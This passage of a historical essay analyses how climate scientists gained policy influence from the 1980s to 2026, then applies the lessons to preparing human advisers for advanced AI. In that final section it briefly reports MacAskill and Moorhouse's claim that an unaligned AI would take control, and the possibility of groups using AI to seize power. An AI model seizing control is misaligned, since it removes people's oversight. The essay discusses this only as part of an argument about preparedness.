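According to *Climate Surprises* (Hansen, 1989), the transcript of the hearing, Hansen had written that better models were very unlikely to overturn the broad conclusion that a rapid increase in greenhouse gases would intensify drought at most low and middle latitudes. The office added a paragraph, in the first person, saying that such conclusions would probably change as the models evolved and should not be considered reliable. Hansen objected but could not get the office to drop the word "reliable".

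The office also inserted a statement that scientists did not know how much of the growth in greenhouse gases was natural and how much came from human activity. Hansen managed to exclude CFCs, which have no natural source, from the statement. He thought the revised version was technically correct, but he would not have written it.

At the hearing, Gore asked Hansen why he had contradicted himself and added that he thought he knew the answer, presumably because Hansen had warned him. Hansen replied that he had not written the paragraph. He said he didn't mind officials reviewing statements about policy. "My only objection is being forced to alter the science," he said. Gore called the changes "a form of science fraud" and promised a congressional "World War III" if anyone punished Hansen. When Gore spoke of the administration fearing the truth, Hansen interrupted to say that people had to distinguish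 truth from opinion.

The exposure embarrassed the White House. According to Nathaniel Rich's history, within days the administration told American delegates in Geneva to support preparations for treaty talks. But that November, at a conference in Noordwijk, the Netherlands, the United States helped block a commitment to freeze emissions by 2000. Hansen's candour may have made the government slightly more willing to negotiate, but it did not change what the government would agree to.

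### The fossil fuel lobby

Industry lobbyists paid much more attention to the IPCC after its first report came out. Two American groups, the Global Climate Coalition and the Climate Council, represented fossil fuel interests at its meetings. While the panel was preparing its second report, published in 1995, many industry groups submitted identical comments several times, as individual experts, through organisations and as part of the official US review. This could make a few objections look like many, especially since reviewers who agreed with a draft seldom wrote to say so.

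The lobbyists also attacked individual scientists. Ben Santer, an American climate modeller, was the lead author of the chapter behind the 1995 finding of a "discernible" human influence. In 1996 the Global Climate Coalition accused him of improperly altering the chapter after governments had met to approve the report. Frederick Seitz of the Marshall Institute made a similar charge in the *Wall Street Journal*. Santer had revised the chapter in response to comments from governments and other scientists, as the IPCC expected him to.

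The panel caused some of its own troubles. The economists in its policy group used figures of $1.5 million for the value of a human life in rich countries and $150,000 in poor ones, and in July 1995 governments refused to approve the group's report.

The IPCC adopted stricter rules in 1993, partly because of pressure from interest groups. Outside experts now had to review each draft, then governments and experts had to review it together, and governments had to approve every summary line by line. These rules made the reports harder to discredit but also slowed the writing. About 700 experts from 58 countries took part in the first review of the 1995 impacts report.

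Agrawala argues that lobbyists would not have spent so much on the IPCC if it had not mattered to policy. Their spending is reasonable evidence that they feared the IPCC would lead to regulation, but weaker evidence that it did.

### The 1992 treaty and Kyoto

The framework convention aimed to prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate but did not define how much warming would be dangerous. Its goal for industrialised countries was to return their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000, with no penalty for failure. The United States had refused binding targets, and most other governments preferred a weak treaty with the Americans to a stronger one without them. The IPCC had calculated in 1990 that CO2 emissions would have to fall by more than 60 percent immediately just to keep the atmospheric concentration from rising.

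The US Senate approved the convention by 92 votes to none, according to *What Trump’s US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean* (Carbon Brief, 2026), an explainer from a climate news site. The convention was probably easy to support because it required so little.

Governments agreed binding targets for industrialised countries in the Kyoto Protocol of December 1997. By then the early researchers' best political contacts had reached high office. Gore was vice president and flew to Kyoto during the negotiations, and Timothy Wirth had led the American negotiators. Wirth had used the "discernible" finding to argue that it was time to settle the science and commit to a binding treaty. But in July 1997 the Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any protocol that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. President Clinton signed the protocol in 1998 but never submitted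 it to the Senate, and George W. Bush rejected it in 2001.

Agrawala, writing a few months before the Kyoto Protocol was adopted, thought that agreements on global environmental problems might depend more on powerful governments and lobbies than on the quality of the scientific assessments. The United States' failure to ratify the protocol supports this view. The evidence from other countries is less clear, because most industrialised countries did ratify it, and it took effect in 2005.

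### Emissions since 1990

In 1990 the world emitted about 23 billion tonnes of CO2 from fossil fuels and cement. By 2025 annual emissions had risen by about two-thirds, to 38.4 billion tonnes (Enerdata, *Global Carbon Budget projects 0.4% decline in global fossil CO2 emissions*, 2026).

Emissions may now be close to a peak. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* projects fossil emissions of 38.2 billion tonnes this year, down 0.4 percent, but the plausible range runs from a 1.5 percent fall to a 0.6 percent rise. Adding deforestation and other land-use changes brings the total to 43.3 billion tonnes, up from 42.8 billion last year, according to CSIRO's *Global carbon budget* (2026).

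The rise in emissions shows only that whatever effect the scientists had was smaller than the forces pushing emissions up, such as the growth in energy demand. It does not prove that they failed. To measure their effect, we would have to compare today's emissions with what they would have been without the scientists' warnings.

Hansen gave an example in his 1989 testimony of warnings having an effect even as the problem grew. CFC production had grown by about 10 percent a year for decades until the ozone warnings began in 1974. Consumers and Congress responded, and the growth slowed sharply. If production had kept growing at the earlier rate, Hansen said, CFCs would by 1989 have contributed more to the greenhouse effect than CO2. The amount of CFCs in the air had still increased twentyfold since 1958, so that figure alone would not show the effect of the warnings.

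CO2 emissions show no comparably clear break. Since 1990, they have grown by an average of about 1.5 percent a year. If they had grown at the 4.3 percent that many forecasters once assumed, they would now be near 100 billion tonnes. But growth had slowed well before 1990, partly because oil became expensive, so climate scientists cannot take credit for most of that difference. Their effect would look much smaller if we assumed a lower growth rate, and nobody knows how fast emissions would have grown without their influence.

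The better evidence comes from energy, where the Global Carbon Project finds that solar power, wind power and electric vehicles are meeting two-thirds of the increase in global demand. Governments supported these technologies partly because of climate change, but also to build industries and import less fuel. The early scientists probably deserve some credit, though it's hard to say how much.

A fall in emissions would not prove that the scientists succeeded, either, because emissions can fall for reasons that have little to do with scientific advice. Oil emissions, for example, will probably drop by 1.9 percent this year, largely because of the conflict in Iran.

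### The United States withdraws

On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to leave the framework convention, the IPCC and 64 other international bodies. The government gave formal notice on 27 February, and its withdrawal from the convention takes effect a year later (United Nations notice, *United States of America*, 2026). The United States is the first country to leave the convention. It also sent no delegation to this November's climate summit in Turkey, the second summit in a row it has missed (Gelles and Friedman, *The U.S. Quit Global Climate Talks*, 2026).

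The IPCC has no procedure for leaving, so a government that wants to quit stops taking part. The United States had already done this in 2025, when it missed a session for the first time since 1988. NASA ended the contract for the staff who supported the working group on cutting emissions, and abolished the post of chief scientist, held by the group's American co-chair. The government nominated no authors for the next reports and paid nothing into the IPCC's budget. It had provided about $67 million over the panel's history, around 30 percent of all voluntary contributions.

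American scientists are still taking part. Carbon Brief counts 55 authors from US institutions on the next three reports, and universities and foundations are raising money for their travel.

Experts disagree about how much the American withdrawal from the convention matters. Joanna Depledge, a Cambridge researcher on climate negotiations, thinks it makes little practical difference because the government had already disengaged, and that the treaties "have already done their job" by starting the shift to cleaner energy. Sue Biniaz, a former American negotiator, points out that the United States often brokered compromises, so agreement may now be harder to reach. They also disagree about whether a future president could rejoin without another Senate vote. Biniaz believes the 1992 vote still counts, while Depledge doubts it.

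### The dispute over the next reports

The IPCC's members also cannot agree on when to publish. In October 2026, at a meeting in Addis Ababa, they failed for the sixth time to set dates for the three main reports of the seventh assessment. Many governments want all three in time for the global stocktake, the UN's 2028 review of climate action. *Why a pivotal IPCC meeting in Ethiopia ended in 'profound disappointment'* (Carbon Brief, 2026) names India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia among the loudest supporters of a later date for the reports on impacts and on cutting emissions. A climate envoy from a Pacific island state called the delay a "travesty".

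The case for waiting has some merit. Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, explains that the panel chose its authors only in August 2025, so meeting the deadline would give them less than three years. Supporters of a slower schedule say that fitting the reports to the stocktake would be "politicising" the science. The first report took eighteen months, but its authors had far less research to read and far fewer reviewers to answer. But negotiators have wanted timely reports since Estrada-Oyuela's complaint in 1994, and an assessment is not much use to them if it arrives after the decision.

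Some scholars question the panel's neutrality more generally. *Four scenarios for an IPCC navigating Artificial Intelligence* (Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues, 2025) cites research that describes the IPCC's work as "de facto governance", because its reports influence what scientists study and which policies seem legitimate. The IPCC is neutral on policy in principle, but it still has to choose what to assess. Buck and colleagues nevertheless see value in the process, because governments that have approved a summary seldom dispute it later in treaty talks.

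Governments belong to the panel and decide by consensus, which led to both the benefit that Ripert described and the present deadlock. In 1997 Agrawala suggested letting a large majority approve the summaries, so that one or two governments could not hold up the rest. A similar rule might have settled the dates by now, but outvoted governments would have had less reason to accept the reports.

On 4 December 2026 the members agreed a budget for 2027, which lets the work continue, but they postponed a decision on dates until a meeting in Singapore in March. Jim Skea, the IPCC's chairman, had said that publishing all three reports in time for the stocktake required a decision by the end of 2026. He called the budget agreement encouraging. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the science group, called the IPCC's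 announcement "misleading" because the work would continue only "under very difficult conditions".

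## How much of their influence came from expertise and how much from events?

Governments paid attention to climate scientists mostly when events prompted them to, and they chose which scientists to consult mostly on the basis of the scientists' earlier work. A percentage split between expertise and events would have no clear meaning.

Credit can be split when contributions simply add together, as when two people fill a sack with 100 apples and one of them puts in 60, but not when each contribution achieves nothing without the other. A plant, for example, needs both a seed and rain to grow. Each seems to deserve all the credit, because there would be no plant if either were missing, and the two shares add up to 200 percent.

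It is still possible to ask what explains a difference between two cases, but a factor common to both cannot explain it. The witnesses at the June 1988 Senate hearing all testified during the same heat, so the heat cannot explain why only Hansen became famous. Hansen had the same training the previous November, when reporters did not notice him, so his training cannot explain why they noticed him in June.

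### Three better questions

Three questions about a scientist's influence do have answers, at least in principle:

- Would the policy window have opened without these people?
- Who would have filled the role otherwise?
- What would that person have done differently?

The opening of the policy window probably depended on climate scientists as a group, but not on any one of them. If nobody had measured CO2 or calculated its effect, people would not have connected the 1988 drought with climate change. A study that Allan summarises found that newspaper coverage of climate change jumped in 1987–88 at almost the same time in Canada, Germany, Japan, Mexico, the Netherlands, Britain and the United States. Hansen may have contributed to this, since American news travels, but other countries had their own scientists. The German Physical Society had been studying the subject since the early 1980s and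 warned of a "climate catastrophe" only a month after the Villach meeting of 1985. According to Franz, the German press illustrated the warning with a picture of Cologne Cathedral standing in the North Sea.

The ozone negotiations also helped create an opportunity for climate scientists to influence policy, though they had little to do with the resulting treaty, the Montreal Protocol. In *Transnational Policy Networks and the Role of Advocacy Scientists*, Grundmann (2002) calls the protocol a role model and trigger for the dispute over climate change.

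If Hansen had been ill in June 1988, the Senate hearing would have gone ahead with Manabe or Oppenheimer as the main witness. But his replacement would probably not have announced that the greenhouse effect was already changing the climate, since even Schneider hesitated to say so.

Bolin's case is less clear. John Houghton had the scientific standing to chair the IPCC and might have run a similar assessment, but a British chairman would have upset the division of posts among the larger powers. Goodman had no obvious replacement on the Brundtland Commission. Agrawala compared the IPCC with other institutions that governments could have created, and the same kind of reasoning works for people.

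### A simple model

The three questions can be combined into a rough formula for the effect a person can expect to have:

**expected effect = chance that a window opens × chance that the person is in position × difference from the likely replacement**

A scientist is in position if they hold a policy role, or have the trust of someone who does, when an opportunity to influence policy arises. The scientist's difference from the replacement is how much better or worse the outcome would be with them than with whoever would otherwise have done the work.

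Suppose, using invented numbers, that a scientist is considering preparing for a post as a government adviser on a future treaty. She thinks there is a 40 percent chance that governments will become interested, and a 10 percent chance that she will have the post if they do. She would bring the treaty forward by four years, and the person who would otherwise get the post would bring it forward by three, so she would make a difference of one year. Her expected effect is 0.4 × 0.1 × 1 year, or 0.04 years, which is about 15 days.

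She is unsure of all three numbers, so she varies them one at a time:

| Number she varies | Range she considers plausible | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a window opens | 20% to 80% | 7 to 29 days |
| Chance that she is in position | 5% to 20% | 7 to 29 days |
| Difference from the replacement | 0 to 4 years | 0 to 58 days |

Her effect depends most on how she compares with the other candidate. If they are equally good, she has no effect, however likely the window is and however well she has prepared. If she would give worse advice, her effect is negative. If nobody else would do the job, her effect is four times her first estimate.

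This result depends on the ranges assumed for the three numbers. Doubling any of them doubles the answer, so the one that could plausibly vary most matters most. If someone's chance of getting the post might be anywhere from one in a thousand to one in ten, getting into position would matter more than being different.

The chance of a policy window opening is also very hard to estimate. In 1983 the economist Thomas Schelling thought there was a "negligible" likelihood that the United States, the Soviet Union and China would agree on a lasting programme to restrict fossil fuels. In 1987 the American climate scientist William Kellogg gave several reasons for doubting that nations would unite to prevent climate change. Schelling's forecast about restrictions has held up fairly well. But neither man seems to have expected governments to start negotiating so soon, though both knew the subject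 far better than most people.

The formula leaves out anything a person does to make the window more likely to open. Suppose the scientist's early research raises that chance from 40 to 41 percent. An open window brings the treaty forward by at least three years whoever has the post, so the extra percentage point brings it forward by about 11 days on average. That is nearly as much as she could expect to achieve by seeking the post herself. Keeling and Revelle probably had much of their effect this way, through research that later advisers could draw on.

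### Comparing similar expertise in different circumstances

In three parts of this history, scientists with roughly the same knowledge had very different amounts of influence. Several things changed at once in each case, so none of these comparisons isolates a single cause.

| Comparison | Roughly the same | What else differed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert meetings in 1979–80 and in 1985 | Warming expected from doubled CO2 | Estimates for other gases; the ozone treaty; who took part; what the sponsors asked for | Calls for research, then for work on policy |
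| Hansen in November 1987 and June 1988 | The scientist, his model and the Senate committee | Weather; temperature data; strength of his claim; presentation; publicity | Hardly any coverage, then front pages |
| The AGGG and the IPCC | Much of the research, and Bolin's involvement | Government membership; money and staff; number of experts; public interest | Little notice from governments, then treaty talks |

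Before the first World Climate Conference in 1979, WMO's Executive Committee asked the conference to say whether governments should hold a ministerial meeting. According to Franz, the participants recommended more research. So a lack of questions about policy does not fully explain the scientists' caution at that time.

The sponsors pushed harder in 1985, when Tolba urged the scientists at Villach to encourage a debate about the costs and benefits of "a radical shift away from fossil fuel consumption". The findings on other greenhouse gases also made the scientists bolder, though Franz points out that no cattle ranchers or rice farmers, whose work produces methane, joined the later debates.

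Scientists most likely recommended more because the ozone convention had made a climate treaty seem achievable. But what they recommended is only indirect evidence of their influence on governments.

Besel's *Accommodating Climate Change Science* (2013) compares Hansen's Senate statements from 1986, 1987 and 1988 and argues that he learned to speak to non-scientists. In 1986 Hansen started with how his model worked, and Senator Chafee asked him not to go too fast. In 1987 he still put his methods before his results and called his choice between scenarios a guess. Two senior officials added to the doubts at that hearing, one of them by testifying that nobody had confirmed a direct effect of CO2 on the climate. In 1988 Hansen opened with three conclusions and left the need for better models to a sentence at the end.

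Besel acknowledges that the weather and political interests helped Hansen, but he may still overstate how much Hansen's speaking mattered. By his account, Hansen's presentation was at its worst in 1986, yet that hearing got far more coverage than the one in 1987, when his statement had fewer caveats. Coverage seems to have depended more on what else was in the news than on how well he spoke. His clearer presentation in 1988 better explains why the reporters who attended quoted him so much than why they came.

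The evidence for warming had also strengthened during the decade. According to Hansen (2021), the planet warmed by another 0.2°C in the 1980s, so he could say more in 1988 than in his 1981 paper. Most of that evidence was presumably available by November 1987.

The AGGG's work appeared in four volumes in 1990, but, as Agrawala notes, the IPCC's first report eclipsed them that year. The AGGG's experience counts against an argument by Peter Haas and Casey Stevens, quoted in *Origin and Design*, that science has more potential influence the more independent it is from policy. The AGGG was about as independent as an official panel can be, yet governments took little notice of it. They took the IPCC seriously largely because they belonged to it.

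The IPCC could also call on many more specialists than a panel of six, and it started work just after the summer of 1988. Governments were more likely to set up and pay for a panel on a subject that already worried them, so their support came partly from public attention. The comparison is good evidence that expertise without an official audience achieved little, but it doesn't show how much of the IPCC's influence came from its design and how much from its timing.

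Circumstances changed more than expertise did in all three comparisons, so these can show that circumstances mattered but not that expertise was unimportant. To judge the role of expertise, we would need to compare people with different backgrounds who faced the same events.

Only people who had already done the work could benefit from the heat wave during the Toronto conference in June 1988. The Canadian organisers had arranged by February 1987, sixteen months before the conference opened, to use the results of that year's workshops. Neither they nor the scientists could have known how much attention the conference would get. Plenty of researchers could have written a good background paper that June, but Jill Jaeger had already written it.

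### Did experts shape what governments wanted?

Scholars who agree on most of these facts still disagree about how much the scientists mattered. The political scientist Peter Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, gives experts a large role. By his definition, the members of an epistemic community share values, beliefs about what causes a problem, standards for judging evidence and a practical aim. He argues that such a network can influence governments in this way:

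1. Officials face an unfamiliar technical problem and are unsure what their country's interests are.
2. They ask specialists, who explain the causes and the likely consequences of different actions.
3. The officials decide what they want partly on the basis of that explanation.
4. Some of the specialists gain lasting influence inside ministries and international organisations.

On this view, experts help governments recognize their interests as well as pursue them. For example, a government that had never considered sea-level rise could learn from its advisers that it had an interest in preventing it.

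The best evidence on climate is a study by Haas and David McCabe, which Allan summarises. They compared climate with ozone and acid rain, and found that in each case international organisations gave access to a small international network of experts, which then defined the problem and proposed policies. Ripert's view that taking part in the IPCC made officials more willing to negotiate is consistent with this finding.

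Haas does not claim that experts can override political power. He cites John Ikenberry's study of the economists who helped plan the international economy after the Second World War, which found that experts could agree only on issues outside the main political fights. Energy policy is highly political, so under Haas's theory, one would expect climate scientists to have more success persuading governments to study warming than to burn less coal.

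Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, notes that most research on these networks has focused on scientists and on single cases. This makes the theory hard to test. If researchers mainly choose cases in which experts seem to have succeeded, they will not learn how often similar experts failed.

### Did governments and research bodies use the science for their own ends?

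Sonja Boehmer-Christiansen (1993), in *Scientific Consensus and Climate Change*, gives the scientists much less credit. She describes the framework convention as the outcome of bargaining within and between countries, in which research institutions had an "active but, in the end, minor role". In her account, scientists working for governments took an increasingly neutral position, so every side wanted their advice. Research institutions meanwhile protected their interests by presenting their research plans as relevant to policy, which meant there would always be more findings to wait for.

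The treaty is good evidence for her view, because governments agreed to far smaller cuts than the IPCC had calculated were needed to stop CO2 from accumulating. American scientists had also been much more successful at getting research money than at anything else, and some of the US agencies that supported the IPCC wanted it to buy time.

Boehmer-Christiansen's account of the scientists' motives is less convincing. Shackley and Skodvin (1995), in *IPCC gazing and the interpretative social sciences*, dispute the idea that researchers took part in the IPCC mainly to get more funding, and put more weight on negotiation between the groups involved. Bolin kept the panel from deciding which research deserved money, which the head of a funding lobby would be unlikely to do. Hansen lost half his staff soon after he became well known. But even if she is wrong about why the scientists took part, she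 could still be right that bargaining determined what governments signed.

### Can expertise and events be separated at all?

Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and politics, uses the term co-production for the idea that scientific knowledge and social order take shape together. Clark Miller applies this idea to climate in a chapter of a book she edited on the subject. According to Allan, Miller argues that "climate" used to mean a collection of local weather patterns and came to mean a single system that people could understand and manage only on a global scale. This change made a global panel of experts seem natural, and the IPCC in turn gave experts considerable power to define global problems.

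The history of the field fits Miller's argument fairly well. Climatologists had moved from mapping regions to modelling the whole atmosphere, and many officials knew the subject through Keeling's graph, which reduced the planet's CO2 to one line. The WMO had helped to organise the global research that modellers relied on, and it later helped to found the IPCC. So the scientists' expertise and their opportunity came partly from the same organisations. If Miller is right, it makes sense to separate expertise from events when studying one person's career, but not when studying the whole field.

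Allan objects that a slow change in how people think about the Earth cannot explain why governments acted when they did. He suggests that the new idea of climate prepared people to see a hot summer as part of a global problem, and that the summer then put pressure on politicians.

Haas seems most convincing on how the problem reached officials, and Boehmer-Christiansen on what governments then agreed to do about it. Miller's argument concerns a longer period and is compatible with both. But the ozone treaty and the weather are also needed to explain why high-level attention came in the late 1980s rather than ten years earlier or later.

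### Did knowledge of the climate matter more than contacts?

Prior expertise included knowledge of the climate, contacts and organising experience, but knowledge of the climate did not always come with the other two. Manabe knew far more about the climate than Goodman did, but Goodman was far more active in policy.

Haas (2001), in *Policy Knowledge Epistemic Communities*, also emphasizes political skills, which even a leading scientist could lack. He writes that an expert network's influence depends on whether its members can persuade others, gain a foothold in important institutions and keep their influence over time.

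Hansen's hearing of May 1989 is a good example of how knowledge and publicity don't always go together. He had a new result to present, that warming would make dry places drier, wet places wetter and storms stronger. In *Dry Gets Drier, Wet Gets Wetter, Storms Get Stronger*, a draft chapter of his memoirs, he describes how badly he presented it (Hansen, 2024). He held up a tiny Christmas tree bulb to show the extra heat that greenhouse gases were adding to each square metre of the Earth, about one watt. People told him afterwards that the audience had probably wondered what all the fuss was about.

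Hansen had no drought to help him this time and he spoke poorly, but the hearing was still front-page news because the White House had altered his testimony. When he told Gore's office about the changes, Gore, who knew how to use the story, asked him whether he would talk to the *New York Times* over the weekend. The story appeared on the morning of the hearing. Hansen admits that he missed chances to bring the reporters back to the science.

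However, Gore was interested in Hansen's testimony because Hansen was already a well-known scientist. Bolin also owed many of his contacts to his research. People seem to have needed enough knowledge of the climate for scientists and officials to trust them, but beyond that point more knowledge apparently did little for their personal influence. The Charney panel is consistent with this. All nine members were eminent, but the two who later held senior policy posts, Bolin and Baker, had both run large organisations or programmes.

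The sources may exaggerate how much organising mattered, because organisers leave letters and minutes, and Franz and Agrawala interviewed several of them. A scientific paper's influence on readers who changed their minds is harder to trace. Expertise did have an influence at Villach, where Ramanathan's 1985 paper on greenhouse gases other than carbon dioxide made the participants feel that the problem was urgent.

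Expertise probably did more than contacts or organising skill to give climate scientists as a group something worth hearing, but less to determine which of them had influence. Even very good organising did not ensure that governments or conferences accepted the scientists' findings. The Toronto organisers brought the working group chairs to the city early and briefed them from Jaeger's paper, but the conference called for a much smaller cut in emissions than participants in the workshops behind that paper had thought necessary. Franz concludes that science contributed very little to the figure the conference chose, although the conference did adopt the scientists' idea of a target with a date.

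## What can people preparing for advanced AI learn from this case?

Bert Bolin learned how to get rival scientific bodies to agree while planning weather research in the 1960s, and he was still using that skill in 1988, when governments wanted a climate assessment. Some people who expect advanced AI hope early preparation will help them in the same way. They accept that much of what they learn about today's AI systems will soon be out of date, but they expect to keep the experience, reputation and contacts they gain.

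### The argument for preparing people early

The argument runs as follows:

1. Governments and companies will make important decisions about AI while the technology is advancing very fast.
2. The people who make those decisions, or advise on them, need knowledge and positions that take years to acquire.
3. Some of what they acquire will still be useful when today's research is out of date.
4. Preparing people now is therefore worthwhile, even if little of their current research lasts.

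MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, defend the first two steps. They expect AI that can replace human researchers to drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. To illustrate this, they imagine the past century happening ten times faster, with the Cuban missile crisis lasting 31 hours. At that speed, the 80 months between the 1985 Villach meeting and the signing of the climate convention would shrink to eight. A diplomat new to the subject would have those eight months to understand it and negotiate a treaty, without being able to learn any faster.

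Training people is one of several delays that even very capable AI might not shorten much. If people are still in charge, their decisions will depend partly on what they already know and believe. Political terms also usually last years, finding a new leader can take months or longer, and treaties can take years to negotiate.

The climate history gives some support to the third step. N. Sundararaman, who pressed for the IPCC to cover a wide range of questions, had started out on a study of supersonic aircraft. The findings about aircraft were presumably of little use to the IPCC, but he had seen how a broad assessment worked. Robert Watson's experience organising ozone assessments was useful in the same way.

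The conclusion also assumes that the person being prepared would do better than whoever would otherwise have the job. As in the simple model of expected effect, preparing someone helps only if this is true.

*The Pre-Positioning Problem*, an essay on how advocates could prepare for an AI crisis, gives examples from outside climate. Congress passed the 2008 bank rescue within days, based largely on a three-page proposal that the Treasury had drafted months earlier. A 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks drew heavily on recommendations that a commission had published nine months before the SolarWinds hack became public. The essay acknowledges that these laws came from relationships inside government. American officials came to draft the plan for the IPCC in the same way. Both documents were less than a year old when the crisis came, but the people who wrote them had presumably spent much longer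 building their careers.

### Could AI advisers make this unnecessary?

MacAskill and Moorhouse also set out the main objection, which is that training human advisers will prove a wasted effort if AI becomes far more capable than people. If that AI is aligned, meaning it does what people intend, officials can ask it for advice. If it is not aligned, it will take control and human advisers will make no difference. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this reasoning for some kinds of work. For example, someone who searches for new drugs by hand today may find little that AI would not soon have found anyway.

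MacAskill and Moorhouse think the reasoning fails in other cases because some decisions will come before AI can give good advice about them. A group could use moderately capable AI to seize power, and would then control the better systems that came later. Officials may also lack access to good advice, or ignore it. In March 2025, when the two were writing, American and British civil servants working on sensitive subjects could not easily use the most powerful publicly available models. They add that officials already choose advisers largely for loyalty, ideology and personal acquaintance, even though they could listen to impartial experts.

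Some recent evidence suggests that AI is worse at judgement than at tasks with checkable answers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Policy advice is probably closer to these tasks than to coding, because nobody can check automatically whether it was good. This is a reason to want human advisers for the next few years, but perhaps not for much longer, because models are improving quickly.

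The climate case suggests that it matters who takes part in an assessment, however good its advice is. Officials learned about the problem by taking part in the IPCC, and Bolin doubted that developing countries would trust an assessment made without their own scientists. A correct report written by an American company's AI model could easily meet the same distrust.

AI could also help people prepare, for instance by tutoring a new minister over a weekend. The objection is therefore stronger against training many specialists than against making sure the people in charge know enough to ask good questions and judge the answers.

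### Who has studied this precedent?

At least two organisations concerned with AI risk have looked for historical cases like this one, but neither studied how climate scientists came to advise governments. In 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) asked the researcher Jonah Sinick to study how well people can plan for events decades away. MIRI published a summary after only a few cases and drew no confident conclusions.

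Svante Arrhenius was one of those cases. Sinick found that his formula relating temperature to CO2 is still in use, but that he badly underestimated how quickly people would burn fossil fuels and expected warming to benefit humanity. If governments had taken his advice, they might have burned more coal. His case shows that getting the science right early does not always lead to good policy advice. MIRI's list of cases it had not yet investigated includes "Early efforts to mitigate global warming" and, separately, *Our Common Future*, the 1987 report for which Gordon Goodman wrote the climate material.

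MIRI also looked at a story that closely resembles the argument for preparing people early, but Sinick could find nobody who could confirm it. According to the story, the Ford Foundation set up a think tank in India ten years before the country's 1991 economic crisis. The think tank seemed to achieve nothing until the crisis came, when most of the officials who handled the crisis well turned out to have learned from it.

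*Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (Muehlhauser, 2017) is a study of how young fields grow, written for a foundation that was funding research on AI risk. Its main conclusions cover fields including bioethics, cryonics and the environmental movement, but not climate science. The environmental movement is a poor substitute for climate science because it grew mostly through many small donors, while the climate network of the 1980s depended on governments, UN agencies and a few foundations.

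His account of bioethics comes closer. In the 1960s American doctors faced new ethical questions, such as who should get scarce treatments, but their profession showed little interest in them. A group of theologians, philosophers and others took up these questions with foundation money. When government commissions and courts needed experts in the 1970s and 1980s, this group was available and had a lasting influence on the law. In 1972 none of the 94 medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics, but 84 percent of schools did by 1984. Teachers used the bioethicists' textbook because it was the only one, much as the Toronto conference used Jill Jaeger's background paper.

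Muehlhauser thinks the early funders did most of the obvious things and "got lucky" with how much effect they had. He warns that advocates of cryonics and nanotechnology may have held their fields back by appealing to the public before they had done much technical work, and by disparaging scientists in neighbouring fields. Reid Bryson's colleagues resented him for similar reasons in the 1970s, though his publicity helped get climate before Congress.

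### How long did it take the climate researchers?

Each lag below is the time between a person's first relevant work and the policy role that matters most in this history. The last column adds the lag to 2027 to show when someone starting next year would reach such a role if they took as long.

| Person | First relevant work | Policy role | Lag | In place after a 2027 start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
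| Bert Bolin | 1959: paper on CO2 and the oceans | 1988: chairman of the IPCC | 29 years | 2056 |
| N. Sundararaman | 1971: assessment of supersonic aircraft | 1987: helped draft WMO's resolution on an assessment | 16 years | 2043 |
| Jill Jaeger | 1978: workshop on CO2, climate and society | 1987: steering committee for the Villach and Bellagio workshops | 9 years | 2036 |
| James Hansen | 1981: paper in *Science* | 1988: Senate testimony | 7 years | 2034 |

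The average is about 15 years, but the dates are less certain than they look. Hansen began his temperature record around 1977 and first testified in 1982, so his figure could reasonably be anywhere from one to eleven years. Sundararaman's date is the year the aircraft programme began, but he may have joined later. Jaeger's committee also had less official standing than the other roles.

A bigger problem is that all four lags end in 1987 or 1988, when governments were becoming interested. Bolin could probably have chaired an international assessment in 1975 if anyone had wanted one. His 29-year lag therefore includes a long wait as well as the time he needed to prepare. Someone of equal ability who had started working on climate in 1983 might have had a lag of five years. The table also leaves out everyone who prepared and never got a role.

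Goodman's case is a better guide to how fast a person can learn a subject. He turned what he heard at Villach into a chapter of the Brundtland Report within about two years, but he already had an institute, long experience of energy policy and a place among the commission's advisers. People who already have standing can apparently learn enough about a new problem in a year or two, which may be much less time than experts on the problem need to gain standing.

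### How much time do people have now?

METR's main measure of AI progress is the "time horizon", the time a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. METR's original chart showed the horizon doubling every four months. Newsroom America reports that Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated the chart in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and found that some abilities were still growing exponentially. If the horizon kept doubling every four months, it would grow 64-fold in two years, for example from one working day to about three months of full-time work.

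METR's time horizon estimates depend on how long people took to do the same tasks, which METR knows only roughly. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler reran the calculation with this uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3. At one doubling every four months, that error equals about five months of progress, which hardly matters to someone planning a career.

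The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has used evidence like this to predict when advanced AI will arrive. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They mean an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35–65 percent chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

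The forecasters' main evidence was METR's estimate that the AI company Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to. METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. The forecasters calculated that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Under even their most aggressive model, the chance of this happening by now had been less than 4 percent. They then extrapolated in several ways, and most of the resulting dates fell between early 2027 and mid-2028.

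Forecasts like these can change quickly. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's middle estimate for an earlier milestone, AI that could replace a company's software engineers, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. This revision brought the date closer, but estimates that move by a year or more at a time could also move back.

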